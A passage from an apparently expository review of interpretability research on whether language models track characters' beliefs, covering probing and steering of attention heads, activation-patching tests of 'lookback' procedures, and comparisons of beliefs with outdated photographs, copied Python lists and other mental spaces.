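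The protagonist label is harder. It is true only when two things match, either because Noor saw the swap and the statement names the new milk, or because she missed it and the statement names the old milk. Suppose *s* is 1 if she saw the swap and 0 if not, and *n* is 1 if the statement names the new milk and 0 if not. A linear rule gives each cue a weight and adds a constant:

score = u·s + v·n + b

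The score should be positive when the label is true and negative when it is false. The two true rows of the table therefore require u + v + b > 0 and b > 0, which add up to u + v + 2b > 0. The two false rows require u + b < 0 and v + b < 0, which add up to u + v + 2b < 0. These results contradict each other, so a linear rule on these two cues alone gets at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their labels. A linear probe can therefore beat 75% only if the activations contain more than the two separate cues, such as a signal that combines them, which the model would have to compute because the probe can't.

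Zhu and colleagues also tested their ten best heads against a 75% baseline. All ten were significantly above it, but by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The margin is less certain than the tests suggest, because the correction covers only ten comparisons when the heads were selected from 1,024, and the 100 splits reuse the same stories.

The pattern of errors is better evidence. A rule that gets three rows right makes all its mistakes in the fourth, so it scores 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories. These could be averages over rules that failed on a different row in each split, but then the scores would have varied much more between splits than they did. Layer 10 therefore probably carries a noisy signal of whether the statement matches what Noor would think.

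Probes with a hidden layer, which are not limited to weighted sums, were more accurate overall. But such a probe can combine the two cues itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has combined them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a joint probe to sort the texts into the four rows of the table. The best heads got 78% to 79% right, against 25% for guessing. This accuracy does not establish that a head represents both beliefs at once, because each row is a different pair of cues, and a linear probe can pick out any single row from the cues alone. For example, it can find the last row by adding the signals for "she did not see" and "the statement names the old milk". The joint probe therefore doesn't need the combined signal that makes the protagonist result interesting. This matters because the joint probe supplied the most effective direction for steering.

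### Changing the answers

To find out whether the model uses these signals, Zhu and colleagues steered the 16 heads with the best probe scores while the model answered Forward Belief questions. They changed each head's output as follows:

new output = old output + α × (standard deviation along the direction) × (direction)

The direction comes from the weights of a probe, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose α and the number of heads by trying a range of values. They tested two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on 100 true-belief stories and the 100 matching false-belief stories. Each question had two options, labelled a and b.

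| Direction of steering | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Protagonist label true | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Oracle label false | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
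| Joint: protagonist true, oracle false | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral along the joint direction doubled its score on false-belief stories and nearly doubled the share of pairs in which it got both stories right. Steering along random directions did almost nothing, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

Steering towards the protagonist belief alone didn't help either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal may have overpowered it. Alternatively, later layers may not use the signal that the protagonist probe found. Steering did work along another direction, but a probe can build that direction from two separate cues, so the success doesn't show that the model really tracks beliefs.

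The paper's appendix lists every answer that changed under steering. In the false-belief stories, 33 of Mistral's answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. In the true-belief stories, ten went from right to wrong. Three of those ten still gave the right letter, but in a form the grading program rejected. In the other seven, the steered model chose the outdated belief even though the character had noticed the change. For example, Ravi watches a monkey eat his ripe mangoes, and the steered model answers that he believes the branch still has them.

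Apart from the three formatting failures, every change was towards the outdated belief, so steering may have pushed all of Mistral's answers in that direction. This would raise the score for getting both stories right only if the model was already more likely to give the outdated answer when the character had missed the change. That was true before steering, when Mistral correctly gave the outdated answer in 33% of the false-belief stories but made mistakes of any kind in only 5% of the true-belief stories. On this reading, steering corrected a strong bias towards reality and exposed a distinction already present in the model.

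The unsteered answers support that reading. In at least a dozen of the 33 false-belief stories that Mistral got right with steering, its unsteered answer had already given the correct belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, for instance, Kofi fails to notice a storm, and the unsteered model chose option b, which said he believes a storm is coming. After the letter, however, it wrote that he believes the weather is perfect for sailing, "but he is wrong". This is good evidence that the model had followed Kofi's belief, but it also means that part of the 33-point gain came from matching beliefs to the right letters.

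DeepSeek's result looks much more like a shift in bias than a gain in ability. Its false-belief score rose by 27 points and its true-belief score fell by 10, but it got both stories right in only one more pair out of 100. Random steering did slightly better on that measure. A model that had become better at tracking what Noor knows should have passed more pairs.

The printed answers suggest that the bias was towards the first option, a. DeepSeek changed 59 answers, 56 of them from option b to option a, whereas a push towards outdated beliefs would explain only 48 of the changes. At least 30 of DeepSeek's 53 original mistakes on false-belief stories were b answers, so favouring a would raise its score on those stories without any better grasp of beliefs. A bias towards a doesn't explain Mistral's improvement, since 18 of its 33 corrected answers were a and 15 were b. Zhu and colleagues don't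 report these counts. Running the questions again with the options swapped would be a simple check.

### Other tasks and other stories

If the directions represent beliefs in general, they should also work on questions the probes were not trained on. Zhu and colleagues applied the joint directions from Forward Belief to the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Both right, no steering | Random direction | Direction from Forward Belief |
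|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Action, Mistral | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| Forward Action, DeepSeek | 31% | 29% | 37% |
| Backward Belief, Mistral | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| Backward Belief, DeepSeek | 29% | 32% | 28% |

Three of the four scores improved, but while Mistral's score on Backward Belief rose, its score on the true-belief questions fell from 91% to 73%. The same directions also helped on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about moved objects. Steering raised Mistral's false-belief score on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. Its score over all ToMi questions rose by only 1.9 points. The same steering had almost no effect on tests of general knowledge and grammar, so it did not simply make the model better or worse at everything.

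Zhu and colleagues also measured which words in a story most affected the activations along these directions. The words with the strongest effects described the character's goal and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A reader would need this information to work out both beliefs.

They suggest that the directions may have a "more universal function as belief representations". The transfer shows that Mistral's improvement wasn't tied to one wording of the question. But the outdated answer is right in all of these false-belief tests, so a general push towards it would also transfer. A better test would use stories in which the character's false belief doesn't match the earlier state of the world, perhaps because someone lied to her.

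In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered another small model, Gemma-3-4B, on 1,000 Forward Belief questions, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes for 45 mental actions, they found that steering increased activity associated with perceiving emotions and decreased activity associated with questioning. They conclude that success depends on emotional understanding and not on analysis. That conclusion seems premature, because even the steered model scored below the 50% that guessing would give on questions with two options.

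### Beliefs in a video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the method to models that process video as well as text. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which a yellow triangle and a white triangle move between three rooms. Yellow sees white enter the red room, then goes into the green room. White later moves to the purple room. Yellow sees this move only if it has left its door open. The question is where yellow believes white is.

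The scores without steering show why true-belief controls matter. Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It almost always answered as if yellow had missed the move, even when the door was open.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, and found many heads that could separate positive from negative examples. For the basic question about yellow's belief, though, the examples were easier than Zhu and colleagues' four combinations. In the true-belief stories, the probe had to tell a correct statement from an incorrect one, but yellow's belief matched reality. In the false-belief stories, the positive examples used a video from yellow's point of view, which hid everything behind the closed door, and the negative examples used the full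 video, so a probe could succeed by detecting which kind of video was used. Neither comparison requires the model to work out from the full video what yellow missed.

The steering test is more demanding because the models saw the full video. Steering raised the share of pairs in which LLaVA got both stories right from 0.8% to 22.0%, a large increase but still below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each answer. Qwen2-VL's true-belief score rose from 26.6% to 60.4%, while its false-belief score stayed at about 97%. Li and colleagues report that it then got both stories right in 31.2% of pairs. The three scores after steering can't all be correct if they cover the same pairs. With errors on 39.6% of true-belief stories and 2.6% of false-belief ones, at most 42.2% of pairs could contain a mistake, so the model must have got both right in at least 57.8%. The improvement may therefore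 be larger than reported, but the inconsistency makes it hard to rely on. Li and colleagues' results table also doesn't include a comparison with steering in a random direction.

### The strongest claim

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models have internal representations of their own and other people's beliefs, and that these play a "pivotal role" in the models' social reasoning. Li and colleagues go further and call the separation of perspectives evidence of theory-of-mind capabilities. Zhu and colleagues warn that their own results are not evidence of consciousness or self-awareness.

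If language models do represent beliefs internally, their failures on the sceptics' altered stories are weaker evidence against belief tracking than they seem. Mistral got two thirds of the false-belief questions wrong, yet some of its attention heads carried information about what the character believed. A model that answers "chocolate" when the bag is transparent might likewise have represented Sam's belief but failed to use it.

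The evidence for real tracking comes mostly from Mistral and supports a narrower claim than Zhu and colleagues make. The model distinguishes, imperfectly, between a character who noticed a change and one who did not, and it connects this with what the character would think. Separate tests are needed to show whether the signal survives a change of wording and whether the model normally relies on it. None of these studies ran Ullman's alterations.

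## The case that models follow a systematic belief-tracking procedure

Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral's activations contain information about what a character would think, but a probe cannot show how a model gets from a story to an answer. In a study presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Prakash and colleagues describe a procedure that models could use to get there and test it one step at a time. They asked whether models solve belief stories systematically or rely on superficial associations, and they conclude that the evidence for a systematic solution is strong. One of them, Natalie Shapira, had earlier led the tests in which GPT-4 failed every transfer story with transparent containers.

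### Stories made for patching

Patching works best with pairs of stories that differ in one known way, and existing tests rarely provide them. In one BigToM story, for example, someone opens a gate, and the released water causes a flood. If the gate stays shut, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

Prakash and colleagues therefore built CausalToM, the set of stories that Bob's beer and Carla's coffee come from. In each story, two characters act on one object apiece. The names, objects and contents come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 items, and the experimenters can change any of them without changing the others. Three of the four story templates state explicitly who can see whom, and the fourth omits this information.

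The instructions in every prompt allow the answer "unknown" and state that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. In the template without visibility sentences, Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup.

Of the 15 models the researchers tested, only three answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without visibility sentences: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Gemma-3-27B scored 53% without visibility sentences and 39% with them. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and scored 95% and 92%.

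### The parts of a lookback

A model processes the story before the question, so it can't pick out in advance the details it will need. It could work out the answer to every possible question ahead of time, but labeling the details and retrieving the right one later would be more practical. Prakash and colleagues call this labeling and retrieval a lookback.

A lookback begins with a label, the *source reference*, which the model copies to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at a word in the story beside information the model might need, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later word, where the model needs that information. The model retrieves the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds your coat by matching your ticket to the one pinned to it.

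In a transformer, attention does the matching. The pointer helps to form the query, the address helps to form the key, and the payload travels in the value. The weight a head gives to an earlier word grows exponentially with the match between query and key:

weight ∝ exp(query · key / √d)

*d* is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. If the number in brackets is 6 at "coffee" and 2 at "beer", the head gives "coffee" about 55 (e⁴) times as much weight as "beer".

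### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Suppose Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

In the proposed procedure, the model first gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind, regardless of the word used. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, had already found such IDs in a small part of the activations and showed that editing them could change which attribute a model linked to which entity. They did not determine how the model produces the IDs or which components use them.

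The model then copies the IDs of each character and object to the word for the drink:

| Word in the story | Address (character, object) | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| beer | first, first | first drink |
| coffee | second, second | second drink |

In the *binding lookback*, the model copies the IDs of the character and object in the question to the last position in the prompt, the colon after "Answer". These IDs form a pointer, which is "second, second" for Carla and the cup. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so attention copies the payload stored there, "second drink", to the colon. The colon now holds a reference to the right drink, but not yet the drink's name.

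The *answer lookback* uses that reference, "second drink", as a new pointer. The pointer matches an address at the word "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself, so the model answers "coffee".

If the question were what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer would be "first, second", which matches neither address, and the correct answer would be "unknown". The published pseudocode covers only cases in which the pointer matches an address, so it doesn't specify how the model gets from a failed match to "unknown".

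### An answer that belongs to neither story

The best evidence for this procedure comes from the answer lookback. Prakash and colleagues paired the story above with one that reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so Carla fills her cup first, with tea. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second.

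The researchers then patched the residual stream at the final colon from the second story into the original, one layer at a time.

| Layers patched | Answer to the original story | What the procedure says the colon holds |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | a reference to the first drink |
| after 56 | tea | the word for the drink |

The procedure predicts "beer", even though the model doesn't give that answer to either story and the second story doesn't mention it. In the second story the answer is the first drink, so the colon holds a pointer to "first drink". When the researchers move that pointer to the original story, the later layers follow it to the first drink there, which is beer. By layer 56, the model has already retrieved the word itself, so the patch carries over "tea". The lookup apparently happens between layers 52 and 56.

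These results are based on *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the patched model gives the predicted answer, which is what the hypothetical procedure outputs after the same swap. The researchers calculate this accuracy separately for every layer. Beyond layer 56, the patched model gave the answer from the second story for all 80 pairs.

A model that had memorised replies to stories like these should not answer "beer" after the patch. The patch at layer 40 would leave "coffee" unchanged if the model had not yet started to produce the reply at the colon, and would push the answer towards "tea" if it had.

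However, the test doesn't rule out a memorised *pattern*. A model might have learned to find the sentence that mentions both the person and the container named in the question, and to answer with the drink in that sentence. This rule would work for any names and drinks, and the model could use the binding lookback to apply it. The rule is systematic, but much simpler than understanding what people believe.

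A more technical worry is that any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may translate between the two in arbitrarily complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this under reasonable assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Prakash and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because they got the "beer" result by swapping the whole vector, which involves no fitted translation. They also trained a filter to select the directions in the vector that mattered, and swapping only those had the same effect. The filter is linear, and there is some empirical support for that restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable in a non-linear form.

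### Swapping the labels in the story

One test of the binding lookback used a second story with the same two sentences in the opposite order, so that beer came second and coffee first. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" in the original story with those at "beer" in the second story, and did the same for "coffee". The words were the same in both stories, and only their order differed. If the labels work as proposed, "beer" should now have the address "second, second", and the model should give it as the answer to the question about Carla's cup. The model answered "beer" when the researchers patched layers 33 to 38.

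Another test swapped the labels at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34. The procedure predicts that if the rest of the model runs normally, both the addresses and the pointer will come from the swapped labels, so they will still match and the answer will remain "coffee". It also predicts that if the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, the addresses will keep the old labels while the pointer gets a new one, and the answer will change to "beer". Both predictions were largely correct. The unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, since a patch that did nothing would give the same result, but the change to "beer" showed that the patch had an effect.

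These tests don't rule out that the model ignores the character, since it could answer the question about Carla's cup just by finding the cup. But for questions whose answer was "unknown", such as what Bob believes Carla's cup contains, the researchers also changed only the ID of the character in the question. The answer switched from "unknown" to the name of a drink, so the model takes into account whose belief the question is about.

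### When one character can see the other

If two sentences added to the story state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Bob's ID and the cup's ID give the pointer "first, second", which still matches nothing, so the model needs another step.

Prakash and colleagues propose a *visibility lookback*. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence that says who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the words of the question and answer as a pointer. When the two match, the model fetches information about the character being observed. If this information is Carla's ordering ID, the model can look for "second, second" when answering about Bob and find the coffee.

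To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which the character can see and patched them into a story in which he cannot. They then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

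Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. The researchers think this is because patching the sentence changes only the address and patching the question changes only the pointer, so the two no longer match.

The gap fits a lookback, but it doesn't rule out simpler explanations, and this experiment has no result equivalent to the surprising "beer". The model might just copy "Bob can see" from the sentence to the question, with several attention heads each copying a part somewhere between layers 24 and 31. In those layers, each place would hold only some of the information, so patching one of them might not change the answer. Patching both would also work under this explanation, because together the two patches cover every position that could carry information from the visibility sentence.

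It is also unclear what the model fetches. When the researchers blocked the second visibility sentence from reading earlier sentences, the model produced fewer of the predicted answers, even in layers where the characters' IDs should already be in place. The effect was clearest when they blocked access to both the first visibility sentence and the sentence about the observed character. They "speculate" that the model fetches that character's ordering ID. This is hard to confirm because Carla, the cup and the coffee all come second in their stories, so an ordering ID for any of them could lead to the same answer.

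A third character would help separate these possibilities. But when the researchers wrote stories with three characters, three objects and three contents, none of the three models consistently answered the questions that depended on visibility.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, provide better evidence that models respond to what a character has seen. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and in about as many in Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. When a story simply stated that Anna believed the cup was blue, adding a sentence about visibility almost never changed the answer. Steele and colleagues infer that a model can take a stated belief directly from the text, without a lookback.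 Because they changed only the wording of the stories, the experiment doesn't show how models work out a belief from what a character saw, or which parts of the model do it.

### Other models and longer stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, again with 80 pairs per test, and found the same procedure in both. To limit computation, they swapped whole vectors in these models instead of looking for the smaller set of directions. In Qwen, the binding and answer lookbacks also appeared in the three-character stories without visibility sentences. This matters because with only two drinks, a reference to "the first drink" is hard to distinguish from a general push towards one of two options. Sahin and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own stories, which have two possible locations.

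The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, the source of the story about Noor and the milk pitcher. The correct answer in Noor's story was almond milk, the second of the two milks. They patched the final position with activations from an unrelated story in which the correct answer was the first option, "thrilling plot". When they patched at layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first milk in Noor's story. When they patched after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". This result is more striking than the similar "beer" result because the two stories have almost nothing in common.

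Nobody in CausalToM has a false belief, because nothing changes after the characters fill their containers. The paper's conclusion that it maps the processing of "partial knowledge and false beliefs" therefore depends on the BigToM experiments for the claim about false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues describe that evidence as preliminary, because they could not repeat every test with the BigToM stories.

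In the milk story, the first milk is also the outdated one, so the patched pointer might mean "first", as in CausalToM, or "before the change". The researchers found that the pointer occupied quite different directions in the two sets of stories. A general procedure could still use different directions, but the difference makes it harder to be sure that the model uses the same kind of reference in both.

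Ordering IDs also become less reliable as a text gets longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 facts such as "Ann loves ale" and asked about one of them. (Geiger also co-wrote the lookback study.) In Gemma-2-2B, position almost entirely determined the answer for facts at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the patched model's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby positions. Models compensated by using the name in the question to find the fact, or a direct pointer to the answer word. The same mixture appeared in all nine models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

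Two-character stories are therefore about the easiest case for a procedure based on order. In a story with 15 actions, like some from ExploreToM, a model probably needs other labels too, and it may confuse neighbouring events.

### Successes only

The patching experiments used only correctly answered stories, but this excluded few stories for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which made few mistakes. The choice of task matters more, because Prakash and colleagues wanted stories that models could reliably solve and found most existing tests too difficult. They then studied the three models that did well.

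The prompts also make the task easier. They state the rule that connects seeing with believing, describe the containers as opaque and, like the BigToM stories, don't require the model to infer what a character can see. They allow the answer "unknown", so a model that finds no matching belief doesn't have to name a drink.

A model that fails the transparent bag test could be running the same lookbacks with the wrong information about what Sam can see, or it could be doing something else. Experiments on correct answers can't distinguish these possibilities. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, intervened on wrong answers to questions about what one character thinks another believes. They found a recurring error in which the model relied on evidence for a simpler belief than the one in the question.

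## The case that the machinery is not specific to minds

The procedure that Prakash and colleagues describe copies and matches labels, which a model could do as easily for a price list as for a character's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues compared how a model answers questions about a mistaken person, an outdated photograph and a copied Python list, and found that many of the same attention heads are involved in all three. Steele and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. They compared what a character believes with what is true, and later with paintings, the past and hypothetical situations.

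### A mistaken person, an old photograph and a copied list

The comparison with photographs comes from child psychology, where Deborah Zaitchik introduced it in 1990. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia photographs an ice cream van by a pond, and the van then moves to the market place. The question is where the van is in the picture. A photograph can be out of date much as a belief can, but answering a question about a photograph doesn't require thinking about a mind.

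Sahin and colleagues wrote three stories, about a taco truck that changes streets, a woman who dyes her hair and a library book that moves to another section. Each has a version about a belief and a version about a photograph. The Python prompts have the same structure:

| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away, and then Bob moves his truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
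| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the move | The photographer takes the picture after the move |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then a change to list `a` | `b = a`, then a change to list `a` |
| Right answer | Old location or value | New location or value |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, called an alias, so any change to `a` also shows up in `b`.

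Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin and colleagues repeated some of them with Gemma-2-27B-it, an open model from Google.

### Two groups of attention heads

To find the heads that register outdated information, the researchers paired stories with the same right answer. In one, Alice sees the truck on Juniper Lane and misses its move to Elm Avenue. In the other, she sees it on Elm Avenue and watches it move to Juniper Lane. In both, she would look for it on Juniper Lane.

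They then took one head's output at the end of the prompt where Alice missed the move and patched it into the run where she saw the move. If the head only carries the word "Juniper", the answer should not change. If it carries a signal that Alice's information is out of date, the model should switch to Elm Avenue, the old location in the patched story, which is not the right answer to either story. The mediation score is how much the patch increases Elm's lead over Juniper, in logits.

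For beliefs, 49 of Qwen's 1,920 heads had a reliably positive score. The strongest raised Elm's lead over Juniper by an average of 5.4 logits, which multiplies the odds of Elm relative to Juniper by about 230. Most of the strong heads were in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues say these heads carry a "divergence signal", because it indicates that a representation no longer matches the current state of the world.

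Other pairs kept Alice's situation the same and swapped the streets, so only the answer differed. The heads that mattered here were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and they seem to retrieve the answer. The two groups had only five heads in common. When the researchers changed both Alice's situation and the answer, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores from the two separate experiments (correlation 0.98). Gemma gave nearly the same result. We would expect this if one group of heads determines whether to use the old or the new information and another group retrieves it.

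The heads' divergence scores were also similar across tasks, with correlations of 0.90 between beliefs and Python, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. A few strong heads can dominate a correlation like this, because most heads do very little in any of the tasks. But that does not guarantee a high correlation, since the divergence and answer scores within the belief stories had a correlation of only 0.26.

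The belief scores are closer to the Python scores than to the photograph scores, which is odd because the belief and photograph prompts use almost the same stories. The belief and photograph scores have a correlation of 0.76, so one accounts for about 58% (0.76 squared) of the variation in the other. The rest could come from heads specific to beliefs, or just from differences in wording.

### Steering beliefs with photographs

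A head could take part in two tasks while carrying unrelated information in each. To test for this, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of the belief heads. They took steering directions from outdated and up-to-date prompts in one task, then applied them to the same task or a different one.

On belief prompts, directions from the belief stories moved the model towards the wrong answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions did. Directions from photographs moved it by 23.2 logits and directions from Python by 15.6. When the researchers assigned the directions to the wrong heads, the effect almost disappeared. The effect of the Python directions on belief prompts is hard to explain if the model has only memorised stories about people who miss things.

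Transfer in the other directions was weaker. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect that a task's own directions had:

| Prompts | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Python directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

If one direction served the same function in all three tasks, every figure should be close to 100%. Not all of them are, so the directions seem to overlap without being the same. The researchers scaled each direction to a length typical of the task they were steering, so differences in length don't explain the gaps.

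An effect can also look larger in logits than it is in practice. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues edited the residual stream after layer 41. Removing the signal from false-belief prompts shifted the model by 13.5 logits towards the wrong location, but the model gave that location in only about 5% of cases because it had started with a strong preference for the right one. Adding the signal to true-belief prompts shifted the model by only 5.4 logits but changed 31% of its answers to the outdated location. We therefore can't tell from the 20.9 and 23.2 logits alone how many answers changed.

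The same edits reversed the attention pattern of the retrieval heads, which normally attend more to the old location when Alice is mistaken and more to the new one when she isn't. To find out whether this shift in attention affected the answer, the researchers kept the edits in place but restored the heads' original queries. This undid 21% of the effect on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. The shift in attention therefore accounts for part of the effect, but the signal must also reach the answer by other routes.

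### What the divergence signal represents

In every story, including the one about Noor's milk, the outdated answer is also the first to appear in the text. Sahin and colleagues used Python programs to separate being first from being outdated, because a program can look up any item in a list and can have extra text before or after it.

The researchers measured how similar the heads' outputs were for every pair among 144 programs, and compared the pattern with what each hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis that the heads distinguish copies from aliases fitted well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, while the best position-based hypothesis reached 0.21. In a patching test where the answer was at the same position in both programs, the heads kept roughly 90% or more of their effect.

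A follow-up gave a less clear result. Copies and aliases look different in code, so the researchers varied how the programs made copies and included one copy and one alias in each program. The rank correlation with copy or alias status fell to 0.29, below the 0.41 for the item's position in the original list. The outputs also depended on whether the queried list was a copy, even when the queried item had not changed. The signal may therefore indicate something closer to "this source is separate from the current version" than "this answer is now wrong".

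In every task, an outdated source gives the old value, so an even simpler possibility is that the signal only makes later heads use that value. The steering by Zhu and colleagues also left this possibility open. Stories with a lie would again help to settle the question, but Sahin and colleagues did not test characters who receive false messages or several updates in a row.

### One store for beliefs and facts

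Steele and colleagues studied texts that state a belief outright, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is actually red. A model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is. They wanted to find where in the model Anna's belief is separated from the cup's actual color.

They used distributed alignment search, a more selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching may swap a whole vector between two runs, whereas this method swaps only the part that lies along a few directions:

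patched vector = own vector − own part + donor's part

The donor is the run that supplies the replacement. Nobody knows in advance which directions matter, so a training procedure searches for them. It adjusts the directions, but not the model, until swapping them tends to produce the donor's answer. The researchers then test the directions on new examples.

Suppose the donor text states that Anna believes the cup is green. Steele and colleagues trained directions at the colour word to change the answer about Anna's belief from "blue" to "green". They then used the same directions while asking about the cup's real colour. By their summary, the directions kept 89% to 95% of their effect (their results table gives 87% for the model OLMo-2-7B), and directions trained on the real colour worked almost as well on beliefs. If the model stored beliefs separately, the belief directions should have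 had little effect on the answer about the real colour. They concluded that models write both believed and real colours into a general *value slot*.

The difference lies in which colour the model reads out. Steele and colleagues trained another set of directions at the end of the question, which they call a *router*. This time the donor text described a different object in a different colour, such as a bowl that Anna believes is green. They swapped the router from this text into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. In every test, the model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green". The swap had transferred the instruction to report a belief but not the bowl's colour.

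A corresponding router for reality did the reverse. The two used nearly unrelated directions, and neither could do much of the other's job.

When a story states a character's belief, the task is easy because the model has nothing to infer. But Steele and colleagues also trained directions on stories where the model must infer the belief from what a character saw. In the models without instruction training, the directions for stated and inferred beliefs kept between 74% and 97% of their effect when the researchers applied each set to the other kind of story. The models apparently represent both kinds of belief in much the same way, even if they arrive at them differently.

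In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word could classify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the directions that control the colour in the answer don't depend on that difference and work for both sentences.

### The objection that the method can fit anything

Distributed alignment search is open to the objection that Sutter and colleagues raised about matching networks to algorithms. In one test, they tried to match language models to a simple algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible enough translation between model and algorithm, the match was perfect even for models that could not do the task because their weights were still random.

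This is possible because the activations of a random network still contain the information in its input. A powerful translation can use that information to compute what the algorithm would do and choose activations that produce the required answer. The translation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

Linear translations were much less prone to this problem, and came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Steele and colleagues therefore allowed only linear directions, compared every effect with the effect of random directions, and tested on examples that the training procedure had not used. They also argue that directions that merely fitted the training task would not carry over from beliefs to facts.

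The best safeguard is an experiment that deletes the router's directions during an ordinary run, without swapping in anything from a donor run. Deleting the belief router lowered OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality router lowered its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting random directions, or the wrong router, made almost no difference. This shows that the model relies on these directions in ordinary runs, whereas a swap shows only that they can control an answer.

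One check failed. Adding the belief router to a question already about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. Steele and colleagues think the swap produced slightly unnatural activations. That seems plausible, though it means that adding the router can have side effects.

Sahin and colleagues avoid most of this objection because their steering directions are simple averages, with no training procedure that could invent a match.

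### Paintings, the past and hypothetical cups

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extended the work to other ways a text can depart from present reality. The title comes from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that people use a single mental operation to understand beliefs, pictures, memories and hypotheticals. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these separately, because they follow different logical rules.

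In a typical text, the cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Other versions replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past or an "if" sentence. The researchers trained directions on one kind of context and tried them on the others, using three models with about three billion parameters each. They summarise the results with an index:

index = (effect on other contexts − effect of random directions) / (effect on own context − effect of random directions)

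An index of 1 means that the directions work as well in other contexts as in the one they come from, and 0 means that they work no better than random directions. The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. All three passed the 0.7 threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a shared mechanism, though Falcon3 only just did. Directions trained on statements about the past even worked for statements about the future.

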